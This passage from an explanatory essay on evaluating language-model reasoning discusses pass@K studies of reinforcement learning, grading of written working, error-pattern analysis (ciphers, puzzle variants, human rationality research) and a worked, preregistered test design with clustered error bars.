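Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky answers. They asked the base model to answer the AIME questions without any working, and removed the 12 that it occasionally got right this way. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. They then read the working behind the right answers to the hardest of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the figures were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. So the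 base model's rare successes were not all luck, but six AIME problems are too few to show which model can solve more.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* by checking the working on a larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K runs has both a right answer and correct working. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the working a model writes before its answer.) They compared a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a trained version of it, and used another language model to check each piece of working.

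The base model again caught up after enough tries when only the answers counted. But when the working was checked too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 tries. The gap was larger in 2025, and the base model can't have memorised those problems because its training data ended before the competition. The models differed little on two easier sets of problems, and not at all on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. The trained model had practised only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

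Programming should help settle the matter because guessing is harder there, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues found that training raised pass@K on most versions of a programming test, even with many tries. Both results could be correct, because Wen and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, and the two studies used different training methods.

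Wang and colleagues provide evidence that training can add to what a model can do. They trained models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models began to solve problems they had previously failed in every run. Their success rates correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, which is compatible with the losses that Yue and colleagues found.

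*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how these losses could occur. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and training uses eight tries at once, 92% of those groups contain no right answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems can make the rare solution even rarer. Zhou predicted that the losses would mainly affect problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but often solves within 256 tries. An experiment with 3,000 problems fitted this prediction. But the explanation works equally well if the rare successes are lucky answers, so it doesn't show how much reasoning the model lost.

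The required success rate can also determine which model looks better. On unfamiliar versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, Dragoi and colleagues found that the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After training with a standard method, the figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. On one of the five kinds, however, the base model did much better than the trained one when a single success in many tries was enough. Training clearly made the model more dependable, but whether it also made the model more capable depends on whether very rare successes count.

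### What graders look for in the working

Checking the working can expose lucky answers that a count of right answers would miss. Wen and colleagues told their grader to look for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing steps. One AIME problem asked about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model treated the rhombus as a square, then put the crossing point of its diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem placed it at the origin. Together, the two mistakes led to the right answer, 480.

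Other cases are less clear. Asked for the maximum value of an expression, the base model tried one pair of numbers, got 1/4 and gave that as its answer. It was right, but its working gave no good reason to rule out a larger value. A strict grader would reject this solution for missing a step, while a lenient one might accept it as a sensible shortcut. The strict standard will penalise any model that writes brief working.

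Flawed working can remain common even when the answers are almost always right. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and looked at questions the model had fully learned to answer. After about 400 steps, it answered correctly in nearly every run, but on the median question the grader accepted the working behind only about 70% of the right answers. When the researchers used working from the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model, even the examples with errors improved the copy's success rate.

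The grader can make mistakes too, and like lucky guesses, these matter more when the model gets many tries. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in ten of its 1,024 runs, and the grader wrongly accepts flawed reasoning 10% of the time. There is a 65% chance that the grader will accept at least one of the ten and count the problem as solved.

Wen and colleagues tried to limit such errors by having the grader check each piece of working three times. They reported results for working that passed at least one check, a majority or all three. If the checks made independent mistakes, requiring working to pass all three would reduce the 65% in this example to 1%. But the same grader reading the same text may well miss the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues also read some of the cases in which the grader had rejected all of a model's working, and agreed with its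 objections. This is good evidence that the grader wasn't too harsh on the base model. To find out whether it was too lenient, people would have to check a random sample of the working it accepted.

### Whether the working produced the answer

Even a perfect grader can only judge the written solution, which may not be how the model reached its answer. One of the base model's solutions from the 2025 AIME adds four areas, 468/17, 312/5, 144 and 288, and gives the total as 588. This is the right answer to the problem, but the four numbers add up to about 522, so the written sum can't explain it. After so many tries, luck is a likely explanation, though the model may have done some other calculation that it didn't write down.

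Even when the working is sound, a model may have recalled or guessed the answer and then written a convincing argument for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites many studies which found that written working often doesn't reflect the process that determined a model's output. Correct working is therefore good evidence that the model can produce a valid argument, but weaker evidence that it used that argument to find the answer.

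Training can improve a model's answers without ensuring that its written reasoning supports them. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made the written steps on school arithmetic problems fit together better, but didn't guarantee that the whole argument was valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on its written working, and whether a separate checker could recover the answer from that working. On some tasks, both measures were very low after training, although accuracy had improved. The models could solve many tasks without writing any working, so rewarding right answers did little to make them rely on it.

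A tester can investigate this by changing the working partway through. In the train question from the previous section, the tester could replace "9:40 plus 50 minutes is 10:30" with "9:40 plus 50 minutes is 10:40" and let the model continue. If it answers 10:40, it is relying on the written step. If it answers 10:30, it may have ignored the working, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Asking for the answer with no working helps to separate these explanations, because a model that is then right no more often than chance probably needs its working to solve the problem.

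## What the wrong answers show

The tests so far are mostly scored on whether each answer is right, without regard to which wrong answer the model gave. This discards useful evidence, because different explanations of why a model gets some answers right and others wrong predict different mistakes.

In the train question with an 80-minute hour, the right answer is 10:10. If a model can solve the problem but sometimes slips, its wrong answers should vary, perhaps 10:00 in one run and 10:20 in another. If it is matching, it should keep giving 10:30, the answer for an ordinary hour. If it follows a wrong rule, such as counting 100 minutes to the hour, it should answer 9:90 every time, even though ordinary timetables don't contain that time.

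| | Slips | Matching | A wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one item | Wrong answers vary | The same wrong answer recurs | The same wrong answer recurs |
| Typical wrong answers | Near misses | Answers from familiar text | Whatever the rule gives |
| Other items of equal difficulty | Errors are unrelated | Errors occur where a familiar answer doesn't fit | Errors occur where the rule doesn't fit |

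If a model repeats the same wrong answer, random slips are a less likely explanation, but repetition isn't enough to show that the model is matching the question to a familiar one. To show that, the tester should write down the familiar question's answer before the first run and count how often the model gives it.

A simple measure of repetition is the share of pairs of wrong answers that agree. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n₁ of them are one answer, n₂ another and so on, then

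agreement = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose a model is wrong in 20 runs, answering 10:30 in 14 of them and giving a different answer in each of the other six. The agreement, which is the chance that two of these runs picked at random have the same answer, is (14 × 13)/(20 × 19), or 0.48. If the model were picking at random among five wrong answers, it would be about 0.20. The tester should use normal sampling, because at temperature 0 even a slip will usually repeat.

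### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about humans. From the 1960s onwards, experiments showed people breaking basic rules of logic and probability. In one, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the back. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but few people choose those two.

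Defenders of human rationality borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person has mastered, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having lost the grammar of the language. The philosopher L. J. Cohen used this distinction in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981) to argue that it can't. He argued that the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's own considered intuitions, so people's competence can't fall short of them. The errors people make in experiments must then come from passing conditions, lack of education or experimenters who applied the wrong standard.

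The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joked that people who defend human rationality were like lawyers who could plead temporary insanity, a difficult childhood or entrapment, one of which was sure to work. People who defend a language model's ability to reason can similarly excuse its wrong answers by blaming bad prompts or output limits.

In 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West described a way to test one of these excuses. They defined a performance error as a momentary lapse, for example of attention or memory. If all mistakes were such lapses, a person's mistakes on one task would not help us predict their mistakes on another.

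Suppose 30% of people get each of two tasks wrong. If the errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, will get both wrong. If the same people fail both tasks, the figure will be 30%. In general, with an error rate of e on each task and a correlation of ρ between the errors,

share wrong on both = e² + ρe(1 − e)

A correlation of 0.3 would raise the share from 9% to 15.3%.

Stanovich and West found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on tasks such as the card problem, judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and weighing statistics against a vivid anecdote. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing this research, describes a study with four types of test. Every pair of scores correlated except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation. So the mistakes can't all have been random lapses by equally careful people.

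But some people may be more careless than others. If half of them slip 10% of the time and the other half 50%, the average error rate is still 30%, but 13% will get both tasks wrong, rather than the 9% expected if everyone slipped at the same rate. The errors are correlated even though every one is a lapse. The test rules out the idea that everyone has the same random slip rate, but it doesn't show why some people make more mistakes.

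### From many people to one model

We can apply the test to one model by treating items as the people and runs as the tasks. Suppose the model gets 30 of 100 items wrong in each of two runs. If the errors are independent slips, about nine items should be wrong in both runs. If 25 are wrong in both, most of the errors are tied to particular items, which means that bias, rather than variance, accounts for a large share of the error.

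Differences in difficulty now cause the same trouble as differences in carelessness. If the model slips 10% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half, it will get about 13 items wrong twice without any matching. The tester can correct for this by writing the items in pairs that need the same steps and similar numbers. For one item in each pair, a well-known answer is available but wrong, and for the other there is no well-known answer. Slips should be about equally common in both, while matching should produce extra errors in the first.

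### Old answers to new puzzles

Famous puzzles are useful for this because the tester knows which answer a model is likely to have memorised. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants of them with different answers. The best models solved nearly all the originals, but on the variants o3 was right 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The paper uses "phantom recall" to mean confidently giving a memorised solution that no longer fits.

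In one original problem, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of eight cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. This is the mistake that matching predicts, but the variant was oddly worded. Its ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model explained that it had read this as picking a direction at random. A careful person might also have assumed that the phrase was a mistake.

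Another variant gives better evidence. A condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. A model chose the lions and explained that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. The choice may be defensible, since the other rooms are deadly too, but the explanation fits only the usual riddle. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* compares this kind of error to weak inhibitory control in people, or difficulty holding back a habitual response when the situation has changed.

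Some wrong answers don't fit this pattern. In a variant of a puzzle about measuring four litres with two jugs, one jug already holds four litres, so no pours are needed. An answer of one pour is wrong, but it isn't the answer to the original puzzle, which takes several. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call phantom recall and needless elaboration the dominant errors. The best test of the claim would be how many wrong answers match those of the original puzzles, which their accuracy scores don't show.

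They do pair a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from the same company and report how often both failed the same variant. We can therefore apply Stanovich and West's test by treating the two models as the two tasks.

| Pair of models | Variants both got wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 57 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44 | 32 |
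| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 37 |

Every pair shared more failures than independent slips would produce. Memorised answers could cause this, but so could hard variants or doubtful answer keys. Several variants also come from each puzzle, so failures on them may be related.

The researchers also gave five smaller models a prompt that banned memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but most of the errors remained. The gain is weak evidence that recall had caused the errors, because the prompt also told the models to read the problem twice and check their work.

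### Wrong answers that recur in an economics exam

A model may also repeat a wrong answer when it has no original to recall. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 unpublished graduate problems in microeconomics. Each problem had a version with an added passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Akimitsu asked for answers to each version with and without an explanation, and ran everything five times, getting 45,402 usable answers.

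The added passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The table separates models that by default write long working before they answer, models that can do so but didn't in this test, and models that have no such mode.

| Type of model | Number of models | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% |
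| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% |

All three types lost similar amounts, but the passage affected the consistency of their answers differently. Akimitsu's consistency score is 1 if a model gives the same answer in all five runs, and falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes from one run to the next. The passage lowered the score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models without a reasoning mode. Since the second group was also wrong more often, Akimitsu concludes that these models settled on one diverted answer, while the reasoning models switched between answers.

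The increase of 0.017 is very small, about one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five runs. It comes from only five models, and the conclusion is based on average accuracy and average consistency instead of a direct count of repeated wrong answers. All the runs were at temperature 0, where models normally repeat their answers anyway. The result fits the idea that models without a reasoning mode make more repeatable errors, but a direct count at normal sampling settings would be much better evidence.

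The explanations are more informative. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the passage lowered the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share of answers that followed from the model's own reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. The passage seems to have led models into a wrong approach, which they then followed through. If it had mainly caused slips at the last step, more answers would have contradicted the reasoning. This pattern looks more like a wrong rule than a random slip, but it doesn't show whether the wrong approach came from familiar text.

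### The pull of common words

The clearest evidence that familiar text shapes errors comes from decoding shift ciphers, a task with almost nothing to understand. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode any message, you move each letter back by the same number of places, regardless of the message's content.

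In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 13. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The researchers then changed one word in likely sentences to a similar but implausible one, so that they could predict the mistake. When the right answer mentioned a bridge "of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own", and when it mentioned collaborating with "otters", GPT-4 wrote "others". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the more plausible version more often than the right one.

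We can describe this pull with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from the coded letters by the odds from ordinary English:

final odds = odds from the letters × odds from ordinary text

Suppose the letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. The final odds favour "own" by 5 to 1. If the model decoded more accurately, so that the letters favoured "owl" by 1,000 to 1, the final odds would favour "owl" by 10 to 1. The same process can produce right and wrong answers, depending on how well the model has learned the task.

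GPT-4's worst errors fit this account. With a shift of 10, which is rare in online text, its answers had little to do with the message and were often well-known quotations. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It correctly decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers, and a shift of 2 is inherently no harder than a shift of 3.

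Some wrong answers reused material from the instructions instead. GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" into a sentence about decryption and a programming language. A tester who looked only for famous sayings would miss this pattern.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more working when the answer was unlikely. The rarity of the task mattered much less. The model formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% of the time from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. A gap between common and rare versions reappeared on harder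 tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i", where it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. Training in reasoning therefore reduced the problem without removing it, but we can't tell from these 2024 results how large it is in the models of late 2026.

### Three influences on one task

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used ciphers to separate several influences on the same model. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, with every shift from 1 to 25. Some of the correct answers were common words and others were nonsense.

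Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the model reasons but makes random errors, accuracy should fall as it has to count more places. Accuracy should be lowest at a shift of 13, because a solver can decode larger shifts by counting forward instead of back, so a shift of 25 takes only one step. If the model relies on memory, accuracy should jump at 13, by far the most common shift online. If it favours likely answers, accuracy should be higher on common words than on nonsense.

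All three patterns appeared. Accuracy fell as the count rose, jumped at 13, and was higher for common words. Changing only the likelihood of the answer moved GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%. GPT-4 was almost perfect on a version with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the reasoning the task requires.

The working also showed a second way that GPT-4 reached the answer. It sometimes wrote down wrong letters and then gave the right word, as if it had corrected a spelling mistake. The table shows how often this happened when the letters in its working were wrong.

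| Type of answer | Shift of 4 | Shift of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 34 of 74 | 55 of 84 |
| Nonsense word | 1 of 79 | 19 of 84 |

A preference for real words can explain the difference between the rows, but it can't explain how GPT-4 gave the right nonsense word after getting letters wrong. GPT-4 did this for 19 nonsense words at a shift of 13, which suggests that it had also learned to decode that shift directly, without using the letters it had written. The preference for real words also caused errors. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out all the letters of 21 nonsense words correctly but then gave the wrong word for 14 of them.

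Even the errors in counting were only partly random. With shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. A model can therefore repeat an error for a reason unrelated to familiar text, so scattered errors are a less reliable sign of reasoning than the simple prediction suggests. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combined memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. The evidence comes from one artificial task and older models, but few other experiments separate these influences so well.

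### Mistakes that people repeat

Such patterns can't show that models lack something people have if people make the same kinds of mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models made mistakes in similar places when answering questions about everyday stories. They also checked whether the people had just been careless. In a second group, they repeated questions that people had answered wrongly, mixing them in among later ones, and asked for a written reason.

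People often repeated their mistakes and defended them. An error the first time multiplied the odds of an error the second time by about 3.8. For example, if people who were right at first had a 20% chance of being wrong on a retest, those who were wrong at first would have a 49% chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives the number of people as both 70 and 49. It also says that only wrongly answered questions were asked again, which would leave no correctly answered questions for comparison.

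The retest makes lapses of attention an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but it can't establish matching. Each question had only two options, so anyone who got a question wrong twice had to give the same wrong answer both times. People may also have understood the story differently from the researchers, as they probably did with the stew near the stove, and so had good reason to repeat their answer.

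The argument that people and models both rely on matching also draws on the models' internal workings. Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on a story and replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different story. The second story differed either only in the object, such as a mountain instead of a painting, or in the relation, such as south instead of north. They classed a head as sensitive to content if a change of object affected the model's answer more than a change of relation did. These heads mattered most for the model's resemblance to people.

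This is good evidence that content influences the models' answers in human-like ways. But any solver must track which object is on the stove, so a head that carries such details could also be part of reasoning. There is no matching experiment on human brains, and people and models could make similar mistakes by different means. The model whose answers were most like people's, Gemma 4 12B, was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average of 71%, and their answers were less like people's. The study therefore supports the claim that content tends to mislead both people and models, but it doesn't show that the best models solve these problems mainly by matching.

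### Why a yes-or-no verdict is doubtful

Studies of how models do arithmetic also suggest that several processes run at once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. When it had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represented Texas and then Austin. Replacing the internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the intermediate step affected the result. The researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised association operating alongside the two-step process.

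These findings make it risky to judge a model from its errors alone. Suppose a model works out the answer correctly in 70% of runs and recalls a familiar answer in the other 30%. On a famous puzzle it will always be right, because both methods give the same answer. On a variant with a different answer, it will be right 70% of the time, and every error will be the familiar answer. Someone who read only the errors would conclude that the model was just recalling answers, although it had reasoned in most runs.

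Wrong answers are good evidence of why the model failed. To estimate how often it reasons, the tester also has to count its right answers on variants where recall would fail, and allow for lucky guesses. The estimate may differ between a cipher shift of 13 and a shift of 4, or between common words and nonsense, so a claim that a model "reasons" or "matches" should name the kind of item and say how often the model does each.

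## A worked test from claim to verdict

Suppose someone claims that a model can solve short scheduling puzzles by reasoning, but not consistently. To check this, a tester takes 50 types of puzzle, writes four versions of each, and runs the model ten times on each version, which gives 2,000 answers. The model, the test and its results are invented, but the guidance and studies relevant to them are real.

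One type starts from a familiar puzzle. Ana, Ben and Carla need an hour together between 9:00 and 17:00. Ana is busy from 9:00 to 10:30, Ben from 11:00 to 12:00 and Carla from 13:00 to 14:00. What is the earliest time they can start? They are all free from 10:30 to 11:00, but that is too short, so the answer is 12:00.

The other three versions have new times. One changes nothing else, one mentions a busy colleague who isn't coming, and one adds a rule that nobody may start the meeting within 15 minutes of finishing something else. In the version with the rule, Ana is busy from 9:00 to 11:00, Ben from 11:30 to 13:00 and Carla from 14:00 to 15:00, so the right answer is 15:15. A model that ignores the rule will answer 13:00, and one that repeats the answer to the familiar puzzle will answer 12:00. With the original times, both mistakes would have produced 12:00, and the tester couldn't have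 told which one the model had made.

### The plan

The tester fills in the template for a testable claim before the first run, and adds rules for reading the results.

| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | One dated version at temperature 1, with a fixed reasoning effort, no tools and one prompt that asks for working and an answer |
| Puzzles | A program draws 50 puzzles at random from a list of 3,000 published ones and makes three altered versions of each |
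| Runs | Ten for each version, with no extra runs once the results are in |
| Working | Two people check the working behind four right answers to altered versions of each type, picked at random (or all of them, if there are fewer) |
| "Can solve by reasoning" | At least 50% of answers to altered versions are right and have valid working |
| "Not consistently" | Fewer than 95% of answers to altered versions are right, and at least 50 of the 150 altered versions get both right and wrong answers |
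| Familiar answers | If they make up more than half of the wrong answers, the verdict must say so |
| Admissible excuses | The tester replaces a puzzle if two people disagree beforehand about what it asks, and reruns an answer once if it stops at the output limit. Nothing else counts |
| Refuting result | The whole error bar is below 50% for the first condition or above 95% for the second, or fewer than 50 altered versions have mixed results |

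If an error bar includes a threshold, the test leaves that part of the claim undecided.

The answer key also needs care, because a puzzle can have more than one right answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes grading calendar puzzles by checking that the proposed time breaks no constraints, which would accept any free hour. Asking for the earliest free hour leaves only one right answer, and a short program can find it by trying each start time in order. For logic puzzles, *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a method that starts from a random solution and adds clues until no other solution fits.

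The program must also vary which gap is long enough. In the familiar puzzle it is the gap after Ben's engagement. If it were the same in every version, a model could always answer correctly by naming Ben's finishing time. Even with varied gaps, the earliest start in a puzzle without the extra rule is always either 9:00 or somebody's finishing time. Guessing among these four times would succeed about 25% of the time, well below the 50% threshold.

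### Registering the plan in advance

The tester then publishes the plan with a date on it, which researchers call preregistration. The practice comes from clinical trials. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for it when language technology researchers rarely discussed it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, now calls it best practice.

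In the Network's version, the tester drafts the report of the results before starting work with the model, and so has to decide what to say about an unwelcome result before knowing whether there will be one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, did something similar. Before scoring the test questions, it set out each claim, the numbers that would support it and the wording to use if the claim failed. Nine of the thirteen outcomes came out exactly as specified.

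Preregistration offers less protection when the model is already available, because a tester can try many prompts in private, keep the one that gives the desired result and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 set-ups on two tasks with no real effect to find. In 67 cases a set-up produced a false effect on one model, and in 49 of these (73%) the effect disappeared on the next. The median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

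That solution suits a claim about language models in general, but not one about a single named model. For a named model, the tester can register the program that makes the puzzles and generate the puzzles afterwards, so nobody can have tried them. New puzzles won't reveal whether the tester chose a prompt because it makes the model fail, so the plan should also list every prompt the tester tried, and the tester should try prompts on separate puzzles. The International Network recommends both precautions, and says that tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score is among the most common and consequential mistakes.

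### Four results that average 70%

The table gives four invented results. In each, 1,400 of the 2,000 answers are right.

| Result | Right on familiar versions | Right on altered versions | Altered versions with mixed results | Right answers with valid working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 70% | 70% | 146 of 150 | 95% | Supports the claim |
| Familiar answers | 100% | 60% | 149 of 150 | 95% | Calls for a narrower claim |
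| All or nothing | 70% | 70% | 0 of 150 | 95% | Refutes "not consistently" |
| Unsound working | 70% | 70% | 146 of 150 | 50% | Refutes "by reasoning" |

If the model's errors are random slips, it solves each version about 70% of the time, and its wrong answers vary from run to run. About 67% of its answers to altered versions are right and have valid working. The original claim describes this pattern, so this result supports the claim for these puzzles and settings.

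In the familiar-answers result, the model is always right on the familiar versions, where recall is enough. On the altered versions it gives 900 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and 510 of the wrong answers are the familiar answer. The model therefore passes both thresholds, but "not consistently" leaves out the main finding. A better claim is that the model solves altered puzzles in 60% of runs and usually gives the familiar answer when it fails.

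The narrower claim can also be tested on new puzzles that don't resemble a famous one. Leaving aside the 510 familiar answers, the model was right in 900 of 990 runs, or 91%. If recall is the only extra problem, the model should do about as well on the new puzzles. A success rate of 60% would count against that explanation.

In the all-or-nothing result, the model solves 35 types in every run of every version and never solves the other 15, so it is not inconsistent in the sense the plan specified. The result supports a narrower claim, that the model reliably solves some types of scheduling puzzle and, with this prompt, fails at others. The tester can then look for a feature the 15 types share, such as people in different time zones, and use new puzzles to check whether it explains the failures.

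Real results can come close to this pattern. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each model five times on each problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. If every problem had a 70% success rate, this would happen on only 17% of them. But the runs used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have given more mixed results.

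Two tests can also have the same average and differ in this way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when given the same table problem again than when given the same argument again, but their success varied more between table problems than between arguments.

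In the result with unsound working, the two readers accept only half of the right answers they check. They might reject one because the model names Ben's finishing time without checking that the next hour is free. About 35% of the model's answers are therefore both right and properly supported. Even if all four solutions from each type got the same mark, leaving only 50 independent checks, the error bar would run from about 25% to 45%. That whole range is below the 50% threshold, so the claim that the model solves the puzzles by reasoning fails by the plan's definition.

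But luck doesn't fully explain the other right answers. If the model guessed among four possible times in the remaining 65% of runs, those guesses would be right in about 16% of all runs, but the observed figure is 35%. The model may be using a decent shortcut, or doing some of the work without writing it down. The plan checks only whether the working is valid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats whether the working reflects how the model reached the answer as a separate question. The tester can safely say that the model is right 70% of the time and often fails to justify its answers, but the results don't rule out reasoning.

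### An error bar of 2 points or 13

The usual error bar for a success rate assumes that the answers are independent of one another. With 2,000 answers and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 0.010. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% error bar of about ±2 percentage points.

This is far too narrow for the all-or-nothing result. Once the tester knows one answer for a type, the other 39 add no information about whether the model can solve it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups:

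SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the usual standard error, n is the number of answers, s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average. The sum covers every pair of different answers from the same type, counted in both orders. If answers from the same type tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows.

Each type has 40 × 39 = 1,560 such pairs. Each pair contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the model always solves that type, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it never does. The sum over 35 solved and 15 unsolved types is 16,380. Dividing by 2,000² gives about 0.0041, and adding SE₀² brings the total to 0.0042. The standard error is the square root, 0.065, so the error bar is about ±13 points. The tester would get the same error bar from 50 answers, one for each type.

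Treating the 200 versions as independent would give about ±6 points, which is still too narrow because versions of a type succeed or fail together. But if the errors are random slips, answers from the same type are no more alike than any others, and ±2 is about right. The tester can't know in advance which error bar will apply, so the plan should specify the clustered formula.

The correction often matters. In Miller's analysis of real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the usual one.

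The right margin of error also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The ±13 points apply to the model's accuracy on the other puzzles in the list of 3,000. That margin is too wide if the tester only wants to know about these 50 types, because another full round of runs would probably give almost exactly 70% again. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made error bars about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

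In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that even a clustered error bar can be too narrow when there are few groups. They recommend a Bayesian model for grouped questions and the Wilson interval for independent ones. The Wilson interval suits the all-or-nothing result because each type counts as one success or one failure. With 35 successes out of 50, the interval runs from 56% to 81%, so the model still clears the 50% threshold.

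### What a small team can leave out

Repeated runs are the easiest to cut, since two or three per version are enough to measure how much the answers vary. Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their programming tests. With two runs instead of ten, the invented test would need only 400 answers. About 63 altered versions would still get one right and one wrong answer if the errors were random slips, and none would under the all-or-nothing pattern. The tester would have to lower the threshold of 50 mixed versions to about 25, since two runs reveal fewer of them. Two runs would also be too few to show which versions the model solves reliably.

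Cutting to one run loses much more. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how models respond to changed prompts, used one run for each version of a question and acknowledges that it couldn't separately estimate variation between runs.

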